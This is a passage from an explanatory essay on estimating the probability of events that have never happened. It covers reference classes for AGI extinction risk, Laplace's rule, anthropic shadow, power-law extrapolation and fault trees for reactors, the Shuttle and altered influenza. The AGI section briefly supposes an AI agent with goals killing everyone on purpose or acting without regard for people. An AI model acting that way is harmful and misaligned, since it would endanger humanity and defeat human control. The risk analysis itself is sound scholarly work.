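He also averaged the estimates in two ways, using the arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average, and the geometric mean of the odds, which in effect averages orders of magnitude. For estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean about 0.1%. For extinction within fifty years, his overall arithmetic mean is 3.75% and his geometric mean is 0.032%, less than a hundredth as large.

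The next table applies five illustrative sets of weights to his results for each class. The weights in the second row follow his order of priority and produce averages close to his published ones.

| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.6% | 0.09% |
| Species 50%, known threats 30%, others share 20% | 3.8% | 0.05% |
| Species 30%, known threats 50%, others share 20% | 2.4% | 0.01% |
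| Species only | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Known threats only | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

Moderate changes in the weights hardly move the arithmetic mean because the largest figures dominate it, so its stability is less reassuring than it seems. Someone who gives known threats 95% of the weight and species 5% still gets 0.34%, more than sixty times the figure for known threats alone.

Suppose a government would pay for a costly safeguard if the risk were above 0.1%. In the first three rows, every arithmetic mean is above that threshold and every geometric mean is below it, so the decision depends on which mean the forecaster uses. The data can't settle that choice, so she first needs a view about what the reference classes are. If exactly one class is the correct guide, and each weight is the probability that its class is the correct one, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean. If each class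 is instead a noisy estimate of the same underlying risk, the geometric mean is more sensible.

### Tests for a class

The cases in a good reference class share the mechanism that produces the event. Delivery vans, for example, crash for much the same reasons whichever firm owns them. Asteroids and AGI share only the feared outcome, and Freitas-Groff expects the figures for known threats to be too low for AGI, because killing everyone by accident is hard and an agent with goals might do it on purpose. The species class looks better in this respect, but disease, hunting and over-harvesting may have no counterpart in AI. He replies that in all of these, a species expands without regard for its neighbours. That description fits AGI only if AGI would act without regard for people, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

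Variation in the rate within the class can help identify a mechanism. By Freitas-Groff's figures, people apparently killed off 62–80% of the megafauna in the Americas and Australia, which they reached suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where large animals had lived alongside humans or their ancestors for much longer. This difference is evidence that newcomers are more dangerous when they arrive suddenly, but the fossils provide no evidence about whether AGI will arrive that way.

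The forecaster should also choose the class before knowing the answer. Anyone who chooses afterwards can get almost any result, as the car recalls and the meat demonstrate. Freitas-Groff guarded against this by publishing many classes, with reasons for and against each, but his weights are more open to this criticism. In the forum discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a reader suggested using the other human species that were alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. Freitas-Groff replied that perhaps one of about eighteen had died out because of us. He thought this too uncertain to include as a class, but because it resembled his result for species in general, he gave the general class more weight. He disclosed this, but the excluded class still affected the total. It would be stricter to write down the classes, counting rules and weights first and have somebody else do the calculations.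 Even this would be only partly blind, since everyone already knows that mammoths are extinct and that humanity has survived its inventions.

Finally, estimates from rival classes should agree closely enough that choosing between them wouldn't change the decision. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of past data, which is good enough for an insurer. The classes for AGI fail this test badly when the decision threshold is 0.1%. They do better on whether extinction is more likely than not, since all five means are far below 50%.

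### Greek exits and new technologies

Philip Tetlock, who scores forecasters' predictions against what happened, thinks people give up on reference classes too easily. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his example of Grexit, Greece's possible departure from the euro in 2015. No country had left the euro before, so the event looked unique. Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, as a state withdrawing from an international agreement or, more narrowly, as a forced currency conversion. He defends the same approach for the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

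Grexit does well on the tests. Debtors and creditors had failed to reach agreement many times before, for reasons that also applied to Greece, so at least one of the reference classes shared the mechanism. Forecasters also learned quickly that Greece had stayed. One outcome can't show that a forecaster chose the right class, but her scores over several hundred political questions will suffer if she habitually chooses bad ones. Tetlock's confidence therefore has the same kind of support as the hospital's corrected models.

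Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree and that no case has a single correct reference class. They consider extinction by AI far closer to unique than Grexit. In their view, animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know. For a technology this new, the estimate depends entirely on which past cases the forecaster judges similar, so it is a conceptual argument in statistical form.

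The worked case mostly supports them. The counts are sound, and a sceptic can check how many genera of megafauna died out. But decisions about what AGI resembles change the answer by factors of ten or a hundred, and no one has ever corrected one of them against an outcome. Freitas-Groff concludes that reference classes give some reason to doubt that the chance of extinction is in the middle or high double digits. Even this conclusion depends on pooling the human record with those of the other apes. He concedes that humans, the one species with a terrible record, are also the most intelligent, so they may be the best guide to AGI.

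Argument can still help in choosing a reference class. Critics call these disputes "reference-class tennis" because each side puts forward its favourite class and nobody changes their mind. Freitas-Groff answers that we can at least see which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. Someone who says 50% has to hold that AGI will be to humans as humans were to mammoths, while someone who says 0.005% has to hold that an agent with goals is no more dangerous than a rock. Counterexamples can also undermine a general premise. If greater intelligence were enough to make a species deadly to others, chimpanzees should have wiped out many of the less intelligent species around them, and they haven't.

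Tetlock's best forecasters typically start from a base rate and adjust it, and Freitas-Groff did the same. He told the forum that the exercise had lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction, but that his final figure was still higher than his published prior. To get from his ten-year arithmetic mean of about 1% to Hubinger's 10%, he would have had to multiply the odds more than tenfold and justify the increase with arguments, because he had already used the data.

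## Estimating from data an event that has never happened

Freitas-Groff needed a special formula for dangerous inventions because no invention had ever ended humanity, and an estimate of zero would have meant that none ever could. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) object to such an estimate in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* because no finite run of experience can make anyone certain about the future. A record without events can still rule out high probabilities, and a longer record rules out more.

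### The rule of three

In the 81 years since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki (Xinhua, *Japan's Hiroshima marks 81st anniversary of atomic bombing*, 2026), nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war.

Suppose that the probability of nuclear use is the same number p in every year, and that the years are independent. The chance of n years in a row without it is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clear run is very unlikely. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would have given the record less than a 5% chance, so the largest value they keep satisfies

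(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the **rule of three**. For 81 years it gives 3/81, or 3.7% a year.

People easily mistake this upper bound for an estimate. If the true probability were 3.7% a year, the chance of 81 years without the event would be only about 5%. At one in a thousand a year the chance would be 92%, and at one in a million it would be almost 100%. So the record is good evidence against 10% a year, but it can barely distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million, and it sets no lower limit on the probability.

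Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody had in a trial. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a seizure, the upper bound on the frequency of seizures is 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. If one of the 300 patients had a rash, its frequency is 0.33%, so listing the two figures side by side makes seizures, which nobody had, look three times as common as the rash.

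The bound is also weaker when a forecaster applies it to a list of disasters. If the bounds for ten independent dangers each have a 5% chance of being too low, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them is. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) corrects for this by dividing the 0.05 in the derivation by the number of events. For ten kinds of disaster that have not occurred in 81 years, each bound rises from 3.7% to 6.5% a year.

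### Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys estimate

A planner who wants a single figure instead of a bound needs a prior. In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. Averaged over all those values, the chance of n clear years is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1),

and the chance of n + 1 clear years is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the latter by the former gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance that n clear years will be followed by another. The chance that the event happens next year is therefore

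1/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's **rule of succession**. After 81 clear years it gives 1/83, or 1.2%.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended a prior that puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. It leads to 0.5/(n + 1), which is 0.6% for the nuclear record. (Freitas-Groff's estimates for inventions match this formula.)

Both priors are supposed to represent ignorance, and Martin and colleagues ask why they should then give different answers from the same data. A motor insurer can ignore the difference because claims soon make the prior unimportant. But when no events have occurred, the Jeffreys estimate stays at about half of Laplace's, even as both shrink with a longer record.

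Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. Taking history to be 5,000 years long, he counted 1,826,213 sunrises and put the odds of another at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds would be incomparably greater for somebody who understood why the sun rises. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates the effect of ignoring such knowledge. The rule gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man a higher chance, 81/82.

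*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule usually overestimates the probability of unprecedented events because it leaves out relevant knowledge. Before any years are on record (n = 0), the rule gives 50%. It would have given that probability for nuclear war in 1950, the first year after two countries had the bomb, and for the collapse of the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, in its first year. The Jeffreys formula has the same fault. The article suggests using 1/(n + M + 2) instead, with M chosen to give a reasonable starting probability. For nuclear war, a forecaster might base M on how often the two strongest powers have fought each other in the past. With M = 50, the probability is about 2% in the first year and 1/133, or 0.75%, after 81 years without a nuclear war. These estimates are more sensible, but the forecaster also has to defend the reference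 class she used to choose M.

The answer can also change with the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. A seismologist who counts the decade as one trial gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. A colleague who counts ten yearly trials gets 10/21, or 48%, and smaller units bring the answer close to 50%. Their version avoids this. After T years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

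t/(T + t).

For nuclear use, this gives 1.2% for the next year and 11% for the next decade. Laplace's rule with decades as the unit would give 10%, so the choice of unit matters little when the record is much longer than the forecast. Sevilla and Erdil also explain why the count can leave out Nagasaki. If a forecaster deliberately starts her record at an event, that event was certain to be included, so it isn't evidence about the rate.

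### Longley-Cook and the colliding airliners

In 1954, the head of the Insurance Company of North America asked his chief actuary, Laurence Longley-Cook, how likely it was that two passenger planes would collide in mid-air. According to Goldman's *Bayes' Gift*, this had never happened. Longley-Cook replied in January 1955 that there could reasonably be between zero and four such collisions in the next decade if circumstances stayed the same. He thought the risk was too large to leave out of the price, and advised the company to buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people in 1956, and another over New York killed 134 in 1960.

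Accounts differ on how Longley-Cook made his collision forecast, which people describe as a triumph for Bayesian statistics. *Predicting events, when they haven't happened yet* (Gesmann, 2015) reconstructs it from five years without a collision. Laplace's rule gives a 1/7, or 14%, probability of a collision in the next year, and the upper end of the 95% interval is 39%. Rounding that to 40% gives four collisions in ten years, the figure in Longley-Cook's letter. In Goldman's account, however, Longley-Cook used data on airline accidents in general. It is also doubtful that a collision had never happened, since Gesmann cites a list of 51 notable civilian collisions that begins in 1922, although the list includes helicopters and spacecraft.

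The two collisions fell within the forecast range, but the range was so wide that this is weak evidence for the method. Gesmann's assumptions implied a 94% chance of zero to four collisions, and a 38% chance of none. The forecast was still useful, because the company only needed to know whether it could safely ignore the danger.

Near misses can supply some of the information missing from a record with no accidents. From 1994 to 2008, no scheduled American airliner was in a mid-air collision, but the aviation authorities recorded 65 critical near collisions involving such planes and 372 potentially dangerous ones. An analyst can use these counts to estimate a collision rate if she can also estimate how often a near collision turns into a real one.

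Albert Madansky and Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation took a similar approach in the 1950s to the accidental explosion of a hydrogen bomb. No such explosion had happened, but Madansky found a list of serious accidents involving unarmed nuclear weapons. Goldman illustrates their reasoning by supposing a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion on each of 10,000 occasions over five years, which gives about a 1% chance of at least one explosion. In 1958 Madansky and Iklé persuaded Curtis LeMay, the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers, to introduce precautions.

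### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

For human extinction, the longest clear record is the history of the species. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

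e^(−μt).

Fossils from Ethiopia show that modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the annual extinction rate is a constant μ, their chance of surviving that long is e^(−200,000μ). This chance is one in ten when μ = 2.303/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. It is one in a million when μ = 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. The rule of three, which sets this chance at 5%, gives a rate between these of about 1 in 67,000 a year.

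| Record | Length in years | Annual risk if survival had a 1-in-10 chance | Annual risk if survival had a 1-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Other evidence is consistent with these bounds. One of the higher estimates of the extinction rate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which gives a typical species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction each year. *Homo erectus* lasted for more than 1.7 million years.

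The calculation assumes that the risk has stayed the same or fallen, so it can't limit the risk from new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 0.04% of those 200,000 years. If they had added a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction in every year since 1945, humanity would still have had a 92% chance of reaching 2026. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, which is their assumption for the sake of argument, the risk in that single year was at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their most cautious bound for nature. (Kennedy's odds are also a reason to doubt that the risk of nuclear use is the same in every year, as all three formulas assumed.)

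The bound has some use when modern conditions make an old danger worse. Anyone who claims that natural diseases now have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also hold that modern conditions, such as air travel, have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the strictest bound in the table. A critic can then ask how those conditions could have raised the risk that much.

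### Can survivors trust their own record?

If an asteroid had wiped out early humans, nobody would be here to estimate the risk. Any estimate based on our survival is therefore prone to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from a sample that contains only survivors. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that our long survival is therefore no reason to think the risk is low. They write that our existence is consistent with a typical region of space being sterilised every 10,000 years and the Earth having been lucky.

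Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom looked for evidence that a catastrophe would not have destroyed along with its observers. If something had turned Neptune into a black hole, for example, people on Earth would probably have survived to detect it. This test doesn't work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space, because it would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it happen elsewhere and live. For this case they used the time of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is relatively late for a habitable planet. If catastrophes often destroyed regions of space, few regions would last long enough to form a late planet, and most observers would live on early ones. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike any given place at most about once in a billion years. They also applied this bound to particle colliders,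 but it does not cover nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or anything else that depends on human technology.

The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the argument contains a basic error. Suppose that a disaster can destroy a planet only after it has formed, and that observers take 4.6 billion years to appear. Early and late planets must then survive for the same length of time. At one disaster per billion years, about 1% of each kind survive, so the proportion of observers on late planets is the same as if there were no disasters. The Earth's formation date is therefore no evidence about the rate of disasters.

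The argument works only if a disaster also stops planets from forming afterwards. In that case, a planet that forms four billion years later has to get through four billion more years of danger, and its chance of doing so is about 55 times smaller. Kent points out that asteroids, supernovae and most of the other dangers on Tegmark and Bostrom's list don't stop later planets from forming. His objection seems weaker for vacuum decay, the danger for which they most needed the argument, because a region that had decayed presumably couldn't form planets later.

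In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described and named a related problem, the **anthropic shadow**, which concerns the traces of past disasters. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a 50% chance of a giant impact, where nine impacts in ten prevent observers from ever appearing. Observers appear on the 500 planets that were not hit and on 50 of those that were. Only about 9% of the planets with observers have a giant crater, although half of all the planets were hit. The deadlier a kind of disaster is, the more its traces will be underrepresented on planets with observers. Beard and colleagues note that most estimates of existential risk ignore this effect.

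The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the anthropic shadow doesn't bias estimates in the way survivorship bias does. The disagreement is about whether observers may count their own existence as evidence. Suppose nine in ten impacts leave a planet without observers, and an observer who sees no crater wonders whether the chance of an impact was 50% or 1%. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 would have observers and no crater if the chance was 50%, and 990 would if it was 1%. If she counts her existence as evidence, what she sees favours the lower rate by about two to one. If she takes her existence for granted, she considers only the planets with observers. The share of those without a crater would be 91% at the higher rate and 99.9% at the lower, so her evidence favours the lower rate by only 1.1 to one. Those who would correct for the shadow take their existence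 for granted. The opposing view is that surviving something dangerous is evidence that it was less dangerous than feared, even though the dead can't draw the opposite conclusion.

The dispute has only a modest effect on estimates of natural extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept the correction for the sake of argument, and assume that a new species needs some further step, such as language or science, before it can study its own past. If extinction is a constant threat, most species that reach this step reach it early, since the others tend to die out first. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 and a step that would normally take a million years, the species that reach it would on average have existed for only about 1,000 years. Humans have existed for 200,000 years, so a very high risk remains unlikely. In their simplest model, the correction raises the bound of 1 in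 87,000 to at most 1 in 53,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

There is one exception. If science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, every observer will have a long record and its length will show nothing. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. They also argue that at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, surviving for 200,000 years would take extraordinary luck, and anyone who allows for that much luck should allow for the chance that science arrives early. (They put the luck required at 1 in 200 million, but their formula gives about 1 in 500 million.)

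### From small disasters to large ones

Often the record does contain events of the right kind, but none large enough. A forecaster can then fit a curve to the smaller ones and extend it. The usual choice is a power law, on which the yearly rate of events that kill more than x people is

rate(x) = C × x^(−α).

C is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly events become rarer as they get deadlier. If α is 1, events ten times as deadly are a tenth as common.

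Suppose that one event in a decade kills more than a million people, and a planner wants the rate of events that kill more than a billion. A billion is 1,000 times larger, so she multiplies 0.1 by 1,000^(−α):

| Exponent α | Yearly rate above a billion deaths |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 316 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 316,000 |

The rate of million-death events is the same in all three rows, but the estimated rate of the catastrophe changes a thousandfold. Measuring α accurately takes more large events than history usually provides. For a pure power law, the standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of events. With 25 events and an estimate of 1, the 95% range is about 0.6 to 1.4, which puts the catastrophe's yearly rate anywhere from 1 in 630 to 1 in 158,000. At one event a decade, collecting 25 takes 250 years.

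Low exponents also make averages unreliable. If α is 0.5, the rarest and largest events account for most of the expected deaths, so any record too short to include one will give an average that is far too low. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who studied the death tolls of wars and epidemics, found tails so heavy that the fitted curve would have no finite average. Since no disaster can kill more people than are alive, they adjusted their method to cap the death toll.

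The power law is itself an assumption. Of the researchers Beard and colleagues surveyed, some used a power law for deaths from bioterrorism, while another used an exponential curve, which falls much faster, for deaths from influenza. Suppose events that kill more than a million people have happened once a decade, and events that kill more than ten million once a century. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 1 and gives an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 for an event that kills more than a billion. An exponential curve through the same points gives about 1 in 10¹¹². More events might show which curve fits better up to ten million deaths, but they couldn't show whether it continues to a billion.

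titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives an example with far more data. Researchers had recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that they followed a power law. Extending the curve to the whole of humanity gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven. A slight downward bend in the line could make the answer a thousand times smaller. The exponent also varied over the years between 1.5 and 3, and across seven orders of magnitude that difference alone changes the result by a factor of about 30 billion.

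Asteroids are a better case because there are physical reasons to trust the curve. Collisions break large rocks into many small fragments and a few big ones, astronomers can count the asteroids of each size, and their orbits follow known laws. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates that an asteroid at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and one at least 5 km across about once in 6 million. Astronomers can also find the large asteroids and calculate where they will go, so they don't have to assume that the next century's asteroids will behave like the last century's. But as titotal points out, the chance of an impact is only part of the risk, and there is no record from which to estimate how likely people are to deflect an approaching asteroid.

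Estimates can vary widely even when the physics is known in outline. Published estimates of the frequency of volcanic eruptions larger than 1,000 cubic kilometres range from one in 17,000 years to one in 1.1 million years. Beard and colleagues quote a researcher who compared two estimates for a solar storm on the scale of the 1859 storm and could conclude only that its probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

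No physical law fixes how often wars and pandemics of each size occur, and people change the conditions that produce them. In 2018 Aaron Clauset examined wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that the relative peace since 1945 could easily be due to chance rather than a lower risk of large wars. The peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend. An estimate that includes the older wars may therefore overstate today's risk, but without them there are few large wars from which to estimate α.

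In 2021, Marco Marani and colleagues published a similar study of epidemics since 1600. The epidemics' intensity, measured as the share of the world's population killed per year, fitted a power-law tail. Their frequency varied greatly over time, so the estimated yearly chance of one as intense as the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.27% to 1.9%, depending on the period. The researchers expected the chance of extreme epidemics to rise up to threefold in the coming decades as environmental change brings people into contact with new diseases. The record therefore supports a rough estimate for an epidemic as intense as that of 1918, which it already includes.

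Extinction requires more than a very large number of deaths. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. A disease that spreads easily through cities might kill billions and never reach a remote island. A curve fitted to epidemics that mostly killed people who weren't isolated gives no information about whether the islanders would survive.

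## Calculating a risk through a chain of causes

Records of epidemics in cities can't show whether a disease would reach a remote island, but an analyst can ask what would have to happen first. For example, a ship would have to sail with an infectious person aboard, and the islanders would have to let it land. Each of these events has happened before and has its own frequency. The analyst can combine these frequencies to calculate a probability for an outcome nobody has seen. Engineers have long done this for machines that are too dangerous to test until they fail.

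### Fault trees, event trees and shared causes

A **fault tree** is a diagram that starts from a feared failure and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. An **event tree** works forwards from an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works.

Where several failures must all happen, a fault tree has an AND gate, and the analyst multiplies:

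P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. If A makes no difference to B, the two are independent and P(B | A) is simply P(B). Where any one failure is enough, the tree has an OR gate. For independent failures,

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)),

which is very close to P(A) + P(B) when both are small.

Imagine a power plant that can overheat in two ways. In a blackout, the grid fails, which happens once in ten years, and both backup generators fail to start. Each generator fails once in 100 attempts. In a leak, a pipe bursts, which happens once in 1,000 years, and the emergency pump fails, as it does once in 500 attempts. If all these failures are independent, the yearly probabilities are

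blackout: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

leak: 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002

either: 0.000012, or about 1 in 83,000.

No plant will run for 83,000 years, but an engineer can use a thousand test starts to estimate fairly well how often a generator fails.

The calculation is wrong if the two generators can fail for the same reason. Suppose that 5% of each generator's failures come from something that stops both, such as water in a shared fuel tank. The chance that both fail is then

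0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.00059,

where the first calculation had 0.0001. The plant's yearly risk rises fivefold, to about 1 in 16,000. Each generator still fails once in 100 attempts, so tests of single generators would not reveal the mistake.

Adding backups makes the error larger. If the owner buys a third generator, an analyst who assumes independence will calculate a risk of about 1 in 480,000. But if bad fuel would stop all three, the actual risk is about 1 in 19,000, barely lower than with two generators.

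A tree also leaves out whatever the people who built it didn't think of, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. If a flood that cuts the grid connection and submerges every generator happens once in 5,000 years, it adds 0.0002 to the yearly risk, more than three times as much as everything in the tree combined.

### Reactor meltdowns

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission used a poll of experts to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the estimate was about one in a million per reactor-year, and the commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

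By the early 1970s, officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted a calculation that would persuade the public. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine, a member of the commission's staff, directed the work. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the project and published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the study the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex engineered system.

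Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. American plants of this kind had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only risks above 1.5% per reactor-year, 300 times the team's figure, so the rest of the team's confidence came from the trees.

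The team then followed the accidents through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population. They estimated that 100 reactors had a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that would quickly kill 1,000 people or more, the same as the chance of a meteor doing so. They thought their probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of about five.

Critics attacked these calculations so strongly that the NRC appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. Tom Wellock, the agency's historian, recounts in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that the committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but according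 to the NRC's summary, they believed the study greatly understated the margins of error. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that this meant the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

The NRC then declared that it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Even some defenders of the study agreed that it understated its margins of error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the average was probably 12 times too high, which would make reactors safer than Rasmussen's team had thought, but that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

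In March 1979, two months after the NRC backed away from the study, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American plants had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. The team's central estimate implied a 2% chance of a melt in that time, and the top of its range implied about 10%. A single accident is weak evidence about the rate, but this one was better evidence about the causes in the tree. The NRC's historian notes that Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important contributors to the risk, and both occurred at Three Mile Island. Official inquiries into the accident recommended more use of the method, and engineers later used it mainly to find weak points in plants.

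The next check of the core-melt figure shows that a short record can mislead. *WASH-1400* (1981) compared the study with operating experience and concluded that the figure could not be an underestimate. A reactor at Chernobyl was then destroyed in 1986, and three cores melted at Fukushima in 2011. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year we should expect about one melted core. There have been five, leaving out smaller partial melts at several early plants. If the five were independent, the chance of so many would be about 0.4%, which would be strong evidence that the figure was too low.

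The three core melts at Fukushima had one cause, so they were not independent. An earthquake cut the grid connection, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. If we count accidents instead of cores, there were three where we expected one, and the chance of three or more is about 8% if the team's estimate was right. Chernobyl also had a very different design from the plants that Rasmussen's team examined. The record therefore suggests a risk somewhat above 1 in 20,000, perhaps 1 in 7,000, which is still within the team's factor of five. It can't show that the team was right in 1975, because the industry improved its plants after Three Mile Island.

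### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. He reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

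Feynman also had a base rate from nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121, or about 1 in 24, had failed. He thought 1 in 50 might be a fair estimate for mature designs, and that great care might bring the risk a little below 1 in 100.

NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. Two losses in 135 is about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two Shuttles would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. So 135 flights were enough to refute the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, but too few to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from 1 in 50.

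The Challenger disaster also involved a shared cause of failure. Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, so that the second would hold if the first leaked, but the cold on the morning of the launch stiffened both.

### Altered influenza

Analysts could eventually check their risk estimates for reactors and Shuttles against actual outcomes. They have no outcomes for a laboratory-made pandemic, and two calculations of its risk using the same simple model differed by a factor of about 40 million.

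The dispute concerned experiments in which virologists altered bird flu until it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn how such a virus might become able to spread among people. The model has two steps:

P(pandemic) = P(a worker is infected) × P(the infection spreads worldwide | a worker is infected)

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) takes the first probability from American laboratory records. Workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had caught four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. The paper takes the second probability, a range of 5% to 60%, from simulations and simple models. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

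The virologist Ron Fouchier ran some of these experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he started from the same records but adjusted them for his laboratory's precautions and the virus he studied. The table restates his steps for a laboratory with ten workers, the number who had access to his.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about |
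|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses (there were none) and counts by worker | 14 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccinated workers | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 |
| All together | 40 million |

He concluded that an infection which spread beyond the worker would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

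Some of these adjustments are reasonable. Lipsitch and Inglesby had themselves written that their figures might be too high for laboratories with extra precautions. But in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), they disputed nearly every number. They called the factor of 10 and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They thought vaccines and drugs would make a worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. The 0.2% also came from laboratories where many workers already had vaccines and treatment, so Fouchier had counted part of the benefit twice. By the rule of three, the absence of viral infections is consistent with a rate of up to 3/2,044, or 0.15% a year, which is hardly lower than their original 0.2%.

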